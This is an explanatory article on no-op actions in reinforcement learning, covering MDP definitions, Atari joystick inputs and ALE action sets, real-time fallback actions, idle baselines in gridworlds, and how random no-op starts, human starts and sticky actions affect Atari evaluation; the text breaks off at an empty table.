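# No-op actions in discrete reinforcement-learning action spaces

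## What a no-op action is in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. Many environments include a "no-op", short for "no operation", an action that lets the agent do nothing for one time step. The name comes from machine code, where a no-op is an instruction that takes up a step and has no other effect. In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft landing, the agent has four actions. Action 0 is "do nothing", and the other three each fire an engine. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Pong, in which the agent can move up, move down or stay.

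The no-op action lets an agent idle, but researchers also use it in two ways that assume they know what counts as doing nothing. In tests on Atari games, they use it to vary when the agent takes over. In work on side effects, they use it as a baseline for measuring the agent's other actions.

### The Markov decision process

The usual way to write down the agent's problem is as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the common form, a list of five items ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

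- S is the set of states, where a state describes the situation at one moment.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it.

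"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state, as Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

A policy π is a rule for acting, with π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes a when it is in s. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total on the condition that the agent takes a first. Both depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards, and the figures below assume the best one. A short equation ties them together:

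Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected V of the next state)

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines a discrete action set as a finite list of actions. It contrasts this with continuous action spaces, common in robotics, where an action is a vector of real numbers. The zero vector in a continuous space has an arithmetical meaning, but a finite list of names has no equivalent. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface of the same name for reinforcement-learning environments, in which a basic discrete action is a single integer. The 0 in Lunar Lander, for example, only marks a place in the list.

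The formal definition treats all actions in A alike. Shuffling the labels in A, and shuffling T and R to match, leaves the problem the same, since every policy has a counterpart that takes the same actions under their new labels and earns the same reward. Turner and colleagues need an action that does nothing, so they add one, written ∅, by a separate assumption after the five standard items. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) likewise assumes a "special noop action" on top of the usual definition. Labels also don't tell the learner what an action does. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) describes a grid-world agent that doesn't know in advance that the action "→" tends to move it to the right, and has to find out by trying. It would have to learn what "stay" does in the same way.

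### A corridor and a belt

In a small example, five cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. The agent has three actions: left, right and stay. It earns a reward of 1 for stepping into cell 5, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. A conveyor belt with a vase on it runs beside the row. While the belt is on, the vase moves one cell per step, and on the third step it drops off the end and breaks. Each state pairs the agent's cell with the number of cells the vase has travelled.

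The agent starts in cell 3 and stays there for three steps:

| Steps taken | Belt off | Belt on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, broken) |

The environment is static when the belt is off, because its state changes only through the agent's actions, and dynamic when the belt is on, because the state also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues count the forces of nature and the actions of other agents as sources of such change, and Turner and colleagues mention the moving hands of a clock. In the corridor, the vase breaks on the third step even if the agent spends the first two pacing left and right, so it would be odd to say the agent broke it by staying.

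Even with the belt off, when staying leaves the world exactly as it was, it lowers the agent's expected reward. Let γ be 0.9. From cell 3, the agent needs two moves to the right and collects its reward on the second, so V is 0.9. If it stays once first, the reward comes a step later, and Q for "stay" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a tenth less. Q for going left first is lower still, at 0.729. All three figures are the same with the belt on, because the reward function doesn't depend on the vase.

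### Actions that fail and actions that never arrive

If the agent tries to go left from cell 1, the wall stops it, and the next state is the same as if it had chosen "stay". From cell 3, however, "left" moves the agent and "stay" does not. A no-op is supposed to do nothing wherever the agent takes it, so "left" is not a no-op even though it has no effect in cell 1.

A no-op and a move blocked by a wall can have different rewards, even though both leave the agent in place. In a gridworld from Sutton and Barto's chapter, an action that would take the agent off the grid leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −1. This penalty is the designer's choice. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, lists three ways to model an invalid action: attach a large penalty to it, map it back to a valid action, or let it behave as a "no-action" action. His example is a chess player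 moving a foot under the table, which normally has no effect on the game unless the foot knocks the board over.

A no-op is different from producing no output, whose effect depends on the software that connects the agent to its environment. Towers and colleagues explain that in Gymnasium, the simulation advances only when the program calls the "step" function with an action. The belt therefore stands still while the agent computes, even if that takes an hour. The vase breaks after the program answers "stay" three times, but it remains whole if the program never answers.

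Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that people often use MDPs as though the world stood still while the agent selects its action. An environment that keeps moving needs a preset rule for what happens when no action arrives. In *Finding the Time to Think*, by Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), the environment advances at fixed intervals and applies a fallback, typically a no-op, if the agent has submitted nothing. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, allow any preset default behaviour, even one outside the agent's action set, and name remaining still and repeating the last action as common choices.

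The two defaults can lead to different states. Suppose the agent in cell 2 sends "right", arrives in cell 3, and then sends nothing for one step. If the default is to remain still, the agent is still in cell 3, just as if it had sent "stay", whereas repeating the last action moves it to cell 4.

If a slow agent needs ten environment steps to choose an action and cannot start choosing the next until it has finished, the default action fills nine of every ten steps. Riemer and colleagues give the resulting loss its own term, separate from the losses due to learning and to acting on old information. In the worst case, where the default action is always a poor choice, the average loss persists however long the agent interacts in this way.

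The effect can be large for current models. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested vision-language agents on 100 small games that keep running while the model thinks, including one with an on-screen keyboard whose keys drift between the agent's observation and its click. GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of the games at natural speed, 57.0% when the clock ran 64 times slower, and 75.0% when the game paused until the agent acted. Pausing lets the agent wait without the game changing, which is not possible in the live version.

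A designer can make doing nothing an explicit action. Majeed suggests adding a default "no-action" entry to the action set for moments when the world moves on while the agent is still "thinking". The decision problem stays formally the same, but the agent can now weigh the consequences of not reacting in time. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) instead uses a separate "no-op policy". The agent's movement and language policies always pick an action, and the no-op policy decides at each step whether to pass it on to the environment. This differs from Lunar Lander, where the no-op is one of the actions the agent can choose.

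### Three meanings of "doing nothing"

Saying that an agent "does nothing" by staying might mean that it sends the neutral input, the signal a controller gives when nobody presses or moves anything. It might also mean that the state does not change, so that T(s, ∅) leads back to s, or that the world continues as it would if the agent were absent.

Whether an input is neutral depends on the controller and can be checked without observing the environment. Whether the state changes depends on the transition function T. It is harder to say whether an action is equivalent to the agent's absence, because T always takes an action as an argument, so the MDP doesn't define what would happen without an agent. That baseline has to come from outside the MDP. Krakovna and colleagues assume that their no-op has "the same effect as the agent being turned off" for that time step.

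With the belt off, the three definitions of a no-op agree. An agent that stays in cell 3 sends the neutral input, the state remains (3, 0), and the vase would also have stayed still without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues formalize this with an inaction function I(s), which gives the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. In a static environment, I(s) = s.

When the belt is on, the meanings of "no-op" no longer all fit the same action. In cell 3, the agent still sends the neutral input, and the vase still travels as it would without the agent, but the state changes from (3, 0) to (3, 1). No other action would hold the state fixed either, so if a no-op must leave the state unchanged, none exists in cell 3 while the belt is on.

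Adding a pressure plate under cell 1 can make the agent's absence differ in effect from the neutral input. Suppose the plate stops the belt during any step that the agent begins on it. An agent that stays in cell 1 by sending the neutral input then keeps the state at (1, 0) at every step. If the agent is removed, the belt runs and the vase breaks within three steps.

| Agent takes "stay" | Neutral input? | State unchanged? | As if the agent were absent? |
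|---|---|---|---|
| Belt off, any cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belt on, cell 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belt on, cell 1 with plate | Yes | Yes | No |

The last "No" is correct only if "absent" means the robot was never installed. A robot that loses power in cell 1 still weighs down the plate, so "stay" has the same effect as turning the robot off.

"Unchanged" has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the designer included in the state. Muppidi and colleagues train agents on timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, in which an agent emits no-ops while it is still planning. The board stays the same during a no-op, but the player's clock runs down, and the player can lose on time. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes a can-collecting robot whose state records only whether its battery is high or low. Its "wait" action never changes that state, but has a positive expected reward because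 people sometimes bring the robot a can, an event the state doesn't record.

The list of actions is open to the same kind of decision. In one of the chapter's exercises, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line between agent and environment when the task is driving a car. The actions could be movements of the accelerator, steering wheel and brake, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. Each list suggests a different candidate for the no-op. If the actions are pedal and wheel movements, doing nothing might mean letting the car coast. If they are muscle twitches, doing nothing means the driver's hands fall off the wheel. If they are destinations, it could mean keeping the current one, while the car continues to steer and brake as before. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one boundary to another, or whether it is "a free choice". The same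 question applies to the no-op, which may be a fact about the environment that an observer could discover by studying its behavior, or a choice made by whoever built it.

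## The view that the no-op is the controller's neutral input

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, came with a one-button joystick. When nobody touches it, the stick is centred, the button is up, and the console receives a particular signal. Under the neutral-input view, that signal is the no-op. Engineers built it into the joystick decades before anyone trained a learning program on the games, so no researcher had to decide what "doing nothing" would mean.

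### The joystick at rest

The robot in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) supports this view better than any emulator. It plays Atari games by pushing a real, unmodified joystick, with a camera pointed at the screen. Five wires run from the joystick, for up, down, left, right and fire. Pushing the stick or pressing the button connects the matching wire to ground, and a small computer reads all five wires just before each frame of the game. If none of them is grounded, the game gets a no-op. The robot's settings also include a resting point. Its motor positions run from 0 to 4095, and the one labelled "Noop Position (Default)" is 2048, in the middle. Position 2130 pushes the stick right and 1925 pushes it left.

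The wiring also distinguishes the no-op from the other actions, which the formal definition of a Markov decision process doesn't. Five wires could carry 32 different signals, but the stick can't point up and down at once, or left and right at once. That leaves three vertical positions, three horizontal positions and two button states, or 18 signals in all. Only the no-op leaves every wire inactive, so an engineer could identify it with a voltmeter, without seeing a game. Rewiring the joystick to swap left with right and up with down would exchange 16 of the signals with one another. Only the two with the stick centred would stay the same, and the no-op is the one of those with the button released.

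### Eighteen actions, or fewer

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) turned these 18 signals into a discrete action set. The software, usually called ALE, lets a learning program play hundreds of Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. NOOP is action 0, and the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describe it as "No operation, do nothing." Each cell in the table below gives the action number for a stick position with the button up, then with the button pressed.

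| Stick | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 / 15 | 2 / 10 | 6 / 14 |
| Centre | 4 / 12 | 0 (NOOP) / 1 (FIRE) | 3 / 11 |
| Down | 9 / 17 | 5 / 13 | 8 / 16 |

According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, most games default to a "minimal" action set, which leaves out any of the 18 actions that have no effect in that game. Breakout has four actions: NOOP, FIRE, RIGHT and LEFT. The remaining actions are renumbered, so RIGHT is 3 in the full set but 2 in Breakout. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) lists the size of the minimal set for 60 games. Freeway and Skiing have three actions each, and 30 games keep all 18.

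*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that some joystick positions are effectively no-ops in some games, and that others are duplicates. In Phoenix, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same result, and its minimal action set has only eight actions. When Castro trained DQN, a standard deep-learning agent, with different action sets, the choice greatly affected its scores.

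The minimal action sets for Breakout, Pong and Asteroids all include NOOP, although a rule that removes actions without effect, read literally, should remove it first. There is good reason to keep it, because letting go of the stick has an effect if the player was just pushing it, and may be the only way to stop.

Not every game's minimal set contains NOOP, however. In the Farama Foundation's *VideoCheckers*, the minimal set consists of FIRE and the four diagonals, and action 0 is FIRE. The joystick still has a resting position, but an agent can select it only if it uses the full action set.

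Common software relies on NOOP being the first action. A comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* reads "No-op is assumed to be action 0", and the code stops if the first action has another name. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has a similar check, which applies when the user wants episodes to begin with random no-ops. VideoCheckers with its minimal action set fails both checks. An error is better here because a program without the check would press the fire button and record that as doing nothing.

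### What letting go does

The same signal has very different results depending on the game. In Breakout, the player presses the button to serve the ball, both at the start and after each lost life. The Farama Foundation explains that until the ball is served, the screen doesn't change, the agent gets no reward and the episode doesn't end. An agent that only takes NOOPs keeps all five lives and scores nothing, and the episode runs until the frame limit. Castro gives the default limit as 108,000 frames, which is half an hour of play.

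Seven other games on the Farama Foundation's list wait in the same way, though not all for the fire button. Bank Heist starts when the player moves in any direction. The entry for Trondead is "any action", which evidently excludes NOOP, even though NOOP is listed as action 0.

Whoever writes the wrapper, the layer of code between the agent and the game, decides whether the agent can wait without serving the ball. In Castro's comparison of three popular libraries, the Stable-Baselines3 wrappers press fire automatically after a reset in games that need it, while Gymnasium and Dopamine have no such option. In the experiments in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), the agent must take a random action at the start of these games.

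Never acting can even be the best strategy, as Bellemare and colleagues found in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because it amounts to refusing to play. Tennis, for example, waits for the player to press fire, so a beginner can avoid losing points to the computer by never serving. In the two-player version of checkers, by contrast, a player who takes no turn for ten seconds loses a point, according to the Farama Foundation's *Video Checkers* page.

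In Pong, a NOOP leaves the agent's paddle where it is. If the ball is in play, it keeps moving, and so does the opponent's paddle, which the Farama Foundation describes as controlled by the computer. The agent's paddle may then be in the wrong place to return the ball, and if the ball gets past it, the agent loses the point.

Pong also raises a problem for this view, because its original controller has no neutral position. As Castro notes, people first played Pong and Breakout with paddle controllers, which have a smoothly turning wheel that doesn't spring back to a centre as a stick does. ALE converts LEFT and RIGHT into small turns of the wheel, and NOOP leaves the wheel where it is. When Javed and colleagues' robot plays Pong, its no-op is a joystick at rest, although the game was made for a paddle.

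"Neutral" means a position for the joystick and no change for the wheel, and neither definition works for both controllers. If neutral meant "no change" on a joystick, a player holding the stick hard left would be doing nothing by keeping it there, even though the spaceship or tank would keep turning. Defining neutral as a position on the wheel would mean that doing nothing moved the paddle back to the middle of the screen.

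In Asteroids, the Farama Foundation again lists NOOP as action 0, this time out of 14. The player's spaceship keeps drifting after the player lets go of the controls, and to stop it at once, the player has to turn it around and fire the engine. This is consistent with the neutral-input view, which is only about what the player sends. But it makes the view less useful to someone who wants a no-op that leaves the environment unchanged, because a joystick at rest doesn't guarantee that.

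### How long one "nothing" lasts

A joystick at rest keeps sending the same signal until somebody moves it, so the hardware doesn't determine how long a single no-op lasts. Designers set this with frame skip, the number of frames each action is repeated before the agent can choose again. The console runs at 60 frames per second. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act on every fifth frame. The later DQN agent acted on every fourth frame, which Castro describes as the most common setting today. *Squeezing More from the Stream* uses the same setting.

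| Frame skip | Choices per second | Length of one no-op |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 17 milliseconds |
| 4 | 15 | 67 milliseconds |
| 5 | 12 | 83 milliseconds |

The Farama Foundation explains that older versions of the environments, by default, drew the number of frames for each step at random, from two to four. One no-op could therefore last twice as long as the next.

With a frame skip of 4, an agent can't let go of the stick for just one frame. It also doesn't see everything that happens while it does nothing. Castro describes how the software usually merges the last two of the four frames into one image, taking the brighter value at each point, and discards the first two. In his tests with DQN, changing the frame skip had a big impact on performance. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) introduced "sticky actions" to make the games less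 predictable. These sometimes repeat the previous action even when the agent chooses to let go.

The size of the neutral zone is also adjustable. In Farebrother and Castro's continuous version of ALE, the agent gives the stick's direction, its distance from the centre (from 0 to 1) and a value for the button. A threshold, 0.5 by default, converts these into the 18 signals. Any push of less than half the full distance therefore counts as no push, and NOOP covers a disc of stick positions. Real joysticks also need a minimum push before a contact closes, but in this version a researcher can change the minimum by editing one number.

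### When the game doesn't wait

Frame skip works because the emulator pauses while the agent chooses an action. In real-time play, the game requires an input on every frame, including frames when the agent hasn't chosen yet. The neutral input looks like the natural default, since a person who hasn't decided can leave the joystick alone. It is also the typical fallback in the real-time setting of Muppidi and colleagues.

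The robot in *Physical Atari* repeats its last action by default. Its motors hold the stick firmly where the last command put it, so the stick doesn't spring back to the centre when the program sends no new command. The game then receives the same action again, at 60 frames per second. To perform a no-op, the robot has to drive the stick back to the centre, at position 2048.

Javed and colleagues measured about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing on the screen and the matching signal on the joystick's wires, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action. This is about as fast as a person, but the game advances ten frames in that time. When a motor strains against something and draws too much current, a safety routine makes the motor's present position its new target and cuts the power for a millisecond. The stick therefore stays where it is instead of returning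 to neutral.

Muppidi and colleagues avoid the no-op in games where it would hurt the agent's play. Their agents play Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake with a planner that takes one to four frames to search possible futures. Ghosts keep moving and Tetris pieces keep falling during the search, so a fast network picks a stopgap action for each frame in about two milliseconds. The planner includes these actions in its search so that it plans for the position the agent will be in when the search ends. The stopgap is always a no-op only in timed Hex and Go, where the board doesn't change while the agent plans. The agent's default action therefore depends on the game, not on any property of the controller.

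Delays inside the agent can produce another default. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies networks that take time to compute, on small Atari-like games, gridworlds and simulated robots. The values inside the network start at zero, so the first actions can be ineffective. Giving the network immediate access to the first image brought no improvement. The network still outputs an action from these zeros, but that action depends on the network's weights rather than on any controller, so the zeros are not a neutral input either.

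### Gridworlds, where there is no joystick

Many of the environments that researchers use to study side effects are gridworlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell. They have no controller wires to measure. Someone playing one on a keyboard could press no key, which is certainly neutral, but a turn-based gridworld doesn't advance until the player presses one. The agent can let a step pass only if a programmer adds a no-op to the action list.

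Some gridworlds include a no-op. Turner and colleagues use the same five actions in all their gridworlds: up, down, left, right and the no-op ∅, which their penalty for side effects requires. Crafter, a survival game on a grid, has a "noop" as action 0. In MiniGrid, a popular family of gridworlds in which the agent turns and walks forward, action 0 is "turn left", and no action has a name like "stay" or "noop".

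This complicates building an idle agent that works in every environment. MOSAIC, a software platform for comparing different kinds of agents, includes one called the Passive Worker. It is meant to provide a floor for comparing performance, show what happens in an environment when the agents are idle, and help find bugs, since an error that appears with an idle agent can't come from a sophisticated policy.

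The Passive Worker chooses its action by name. It uses action 0 if that action's name has a passive meaning. Otherwise, it takes the first action in the list whose name matches one of five words: "still", "noop", "idle", "wait" or "done". If the actions have no names, it uses action 0.

| Environment | Action 0 | What the Passive Worker picks |
|---|---|---|
| MosaicMultiGrid | still | 0, "still" |
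| Crafter | noop | 0, "noop" |
| Procgen | down-left | 4, "noop" |
| MiniGrid | turn left | 6, "done" |
| FrozenLake | no name | 0 |
| Taxi | no name | 0 |

Reading the action names works especially well for Procgen, a set of computer-generated video games. Its first nine actions are the nine directions in order, and the neutral input is the centre, number 4. A program that always took action 0 would run into the lower left corner. So a controller-style action set doesn't have to list its neutral input first.

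The match in MiniGrid is much weaker. The "done" action lets the agent report that it has finished its task. It has no effect in many MiniGrid tasks, so it can pass for a no-op. But in the task where the agent has to go to a particular door, "done" ends the episode, so the agent can't use it to do nothing for a step. The agent gets a reward if it is next to the right door when it takes the action.

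FrozenLake and Taxi are worse, because their actions have no names for the Passive Worker to go by. Action 0 drives the taxi south in Taxi and moves the agent left in FrozenLake. The FrozenLake agent starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four icy grid with holes, where a wall blocks any move to the left. But the ice is slippery by default, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Otherwise it slides to one side or the other, which for "left" means up or down. The supposedly idle agent therefore wanders along the left edge until it falls into the hole in the bottom left corner, after 18 steps on average. A researcher who used it as a baseline for inactivity would wrongly conclude that agents that stand still in FrozenLake tend to fall into holes.

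## Random no-op starts in Atari evaluation

Many Atari evaluations since 2015 have begun each episode with a random number of no-ops, so that the agent takes over at a slightly different moment each time. Without some such variation, every episode would start identically, and an agent could score well by repeating the actions from an earlier successful game.

### Playing from memory

Machado and colleagues explain that the original console had no source of randomness. The emulator in ALE is also deterministic, so each combination of emulator state and joystick signal leads to exactly one next state. Resetting the emulator can leave different values in its timers and memory, but ALE prevents this and guarantees a single starting state. An agent that sends the same signals on the same frames therefore plays the same game and gets the same score every time.

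In a deterministic Atari game, an agent can play well without looking at the screen. If it finds a sequence of 4,500 actions, about five minutes of play, that wins at Pong, it can win every later game by repeating the sequence. Such a policy is called open-loop, because the next action depends only on how many steps have passed. A closed-loop policy chooses its action based on what is on the screen. The two can get the same score in a deterministic game, but the open-loop policy will fail if the ball arrives a few frames late.

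### The procedure

A no-op start is a short program that runs before the agent gets control:

1. Reset the game to its fixed starting state.
2. Draw a whole number k from 1 to 30, each equally likely.
3. Send k no-ops.
4. Let the agent play from there.

The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 both work this way by default. Machado and colleagues describe a version that can also draw zero no-ops. If the game ends during the no-ops, both libraries reset it and continue with the remaining ones. Each no-op lasts one frame because the program sends it before frame skip applies, so the agent takes over at most half a second into the game.

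EnvPool also has a default maximum of 30 no-ops. PyTorch's *NoopResetEnv* has the same default maximum and the same name as the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper, but its documentation describes a series of random actions instead of no-ops. In a game with four actions, there is only one sequence of 30 no-ops, but there are 4³⁰ (about a billion billion) possible sequences of 30 random actions, some of which may make the player lose a life.

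### At most thirty different episodes

If the game is deterministic and the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation, k determines the rest of the episode. Because k has 30 possible values, there are at most 30 different episodes, however many the researcher runs. An evaluation of 100 episodes would contain about 29 different ones on average, and the rest would be exact repeats. An evaluation of 30 episodes would contain about 19 different ones.

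The number of distinct episodes can be much smaller. In Breakout, the screen stays frozen until the player serves, so all 30 starts are the same and produce only one episode, unless a hidden timer in the game's memory keeps counting. Machado and colleagues report that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway. That game isn't on the Farama Foundation's list of games that wait for a button, so a researcher can't rely on the list to find every game in which no-op starts fail.

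Thirty episodes are also few enough to memorise. An agent that can tell the starts apart by their first image needs only one stored action sequence for each. It could need even fewer if it added its own no-ops to the evaluator's, so that different starts led to the same state. If the evaluator sends 7 no-ops and the agent idles for another 24 frames, the game is in the same state as after 31 no-ops. An agent with a frame skip of 4 can idle only in blocks of four frames, but it can always reach one of frames 30 to 33. Four memorised sequences would then cover all 30 starts, provided that waiting does no harm.

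Evaluations often had another source of variation because the agents sometimes acted at random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) followed DQN's evaluation procedure and had the agent pick a random action 5% of the time. A five-minute episode contains 4,500 choices, so about 225 were random. For a tuned version of their agent, they lowered the rate to 0.1%, which gives about 27 random choices in half an hour. The limit of 30 episodes applies strictly only when this rate is zero.

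### Human starts

*Human-Level Control Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2015), which presented DQN on 49 games, made no-op starts widespread. According to *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* by the blogger yobibyte (2017), the paper's evaluation used 30 episodes of up to five minutes, each starting with up to 30 frames of doing nothing to reduce overfitting.

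Later the same year, Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues added a harder test in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They sampled 100 starting points per game from a professional player's games, let the agent continue from each one, and counted only the points it won after taking over. These "human starts" put the agent in situations it might never have reached in training. The table gives DQN's scores under both procedures and the score of an agent that pressed buttons at random from the human starts.

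| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Random play, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,011.7 | 124.5 | 164.5 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393.3 | 246.0 | 804.0 |
| Zaxxon | 4,976.7 | 831.0 | 475.0 |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 303.9 | 1.6 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 16.2 | −18.0 |

From human starts, DQN did worse than random play in seven of the 49 games, including Asterix and Wizard of Wor, but still played well in Pong and Breakout. Gorila, a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues trained on 100 parallel copies of the game, scored 3,324.7 in Asterix from human starts, about half its score with no-op starts. They suggest it may generalise better than DQN because it sees many more states during training.

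An agent that responds closely to the screen can still fail in a situation unlike anything it has trained on, so DQN's collapse in Asterix doesn't prove that it had memorised the game. The two tests also had different time limits. Episodes with no-op starts ended after five minutes, while those with human starts could last until the half-hour mark, counting the time the human had already played. A late start can also lower the maximum possible score. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not when it starts well into the game.

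Researchers continued to report both results. They usually scaled each game's score so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert, then took the median over all games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median for DQN of 93.5% with no-op starts and 47.5% with human starts, compared with 114.7% and 88.4% for their own agent, Double DQN. They take Double DQN's smaller drop as a sign that its solutions don't exploit the determinism of the games.

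Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six improvements to DQN in a single agent and compared it with earlier agents on 57 games:

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Prioritized Double DQN | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

All of these agents scored lower from human starts, and their ranking changed. Prioritized Double DQN ranks below the Dueling and Distributional agents with no-op starts but above both with human starts. Hessel and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a measure of how much an agent has overfitted to its own trajectories. By that measure, Rainbow overfitted the most, although it scored highest on both tests. DQN's gap is 11 percentage points here but 46 in van Hasselt and colleagues'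 results, which cover fewer games and use different time limits for the two kinds of start, so the size of the gap evidently depends on much more than the agent.

### An agent built to memorise

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an agent designed to exploit determinism, to see how well it could perform using memory alone.

The Brute stores every game it has played in a tree. Each node represents all the actions and observations since the reset, and each branch is an action the agent tried next. Because the game is deterministic, an action from a given node always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once. After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the best total reward found from each node. It then replays the best path so far, occasionally taking a random action to search for a better one. It cannot generalize from one situation to a similar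 one.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each, first in the deterministic emulator and then with sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
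| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN never lost more than 11%. This is good evidence that DQN wasn't simply replaying action sequences in these games, even though it had trouble with human starts.

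The test also shows that a deterministic benchmark can rank an agent that memorises actions above one that has learned to respond to the screen. Freeway is an exception, where the Brute barely scored even without randomness, because an agent has to find a good sequence of actions before memorising can help.

Machado and colleagues list as one drawback of no-op starts that Brute-like methods still perform well. A random start adds up to 30 branches near the root of the Brute's tree, but once the Brute can identify its branch from the observations, the rest of the game is deterministic again. The Brute has to store more, but all of it remains accurate. Machado and colleagues make the same objection to human starts, which give the agent a fixed list of starting points.

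Random no-op starts can defeat an agent that has memorised a single action sequence, but not one that has time to learn a separate sequence for each start. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. The version that memorised action sequences did significantly worse under several mild kinds of randomness, including random no-ops at the start. The version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust to the added randomness.

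### Sticky actions

Sticky actions make the game itself stochastic. On every frame, the environment executes the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previously executed action with probability ς. Machado and colleagues recommend ς = 0.25.

The result is a random delay whenever the agent changes its action. The new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and two frames late about 5% of the time. If the agent holds each action for four frames, the new action has a 1 in 256 chance of never taking effect.

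For an agent replaying a memorised sequence, these small delays add up. The sequence runs exactly as planned only if every change of action takes effect immediately:

| Changes of action | Chance that all are on time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | less than 1 in a million |

An agent that makes 15 choices per second can change its action 20 times in less than two seconds. A replay might still work after a few harmless delays, but the agent has no way to correct the harmful ones. It also can't memorise all the variations. Even if each change could only be on time or one frame late, 50 changes would allow 2⁵⁰ different histories, about a million billion. A no-op start allows only 30 histories, and a replay that works for just one of them still succeeds once in 30 episodes on average.

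A closed-loop agent can see that its paddle has gone too far and move it back, so sticky actions can separate the Brute from DQN without making the games much harder for DQN. Of the 60 games Machado and colleagues tested, DQN and the other learning agent did worse than in earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Sticky actions also affect no-ops. If an agent in Breakout has been moving its paddle right and then chooses NOOP, there is a 25% chance that the console receives RIGHT for at least one more frame. Once the console has received a NOOP, stickiness cannot change the NOOPs that immediately follow it. A repeated NOOP can likewise delay a chosen FIRE.

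When the agent selects NOOP, it requests the neutral signal, but the console may receive a different one. The neutral-input view does not distinguish between the requested and received signals. The effect of selecting NOOP also depends on the last action executed, so the state must include that action for the process to remain Markov.

With sticky actions, an agent can still use the no-op to stop an earlier move. Machado and colleagues show this with Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. An agent heading for the edge can switch to NOOP before it lands, and the old move will very probably have stopped by then. If the environment instead delayed actions by a random number of frames, the old move would continue until the delay ended, even if the agent had already switched to NOOP.

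Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also prevent memorisation. But in Q*bert, a random hop near the edge could make the agent lose a life, whereas a sticky action only repeats an action the agent recently chose.

### Current defaults

Sticky actions are now standard in ALE, but researchers still add no-op starts through the wrappers they put around its environments. The Farama Foundation cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210 in version 0.11 and kept two families. Environments whose names end in "v5" repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, while those ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" never do.

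| Software | No-op start by default | Sticky actions by default |
|---|---|---|
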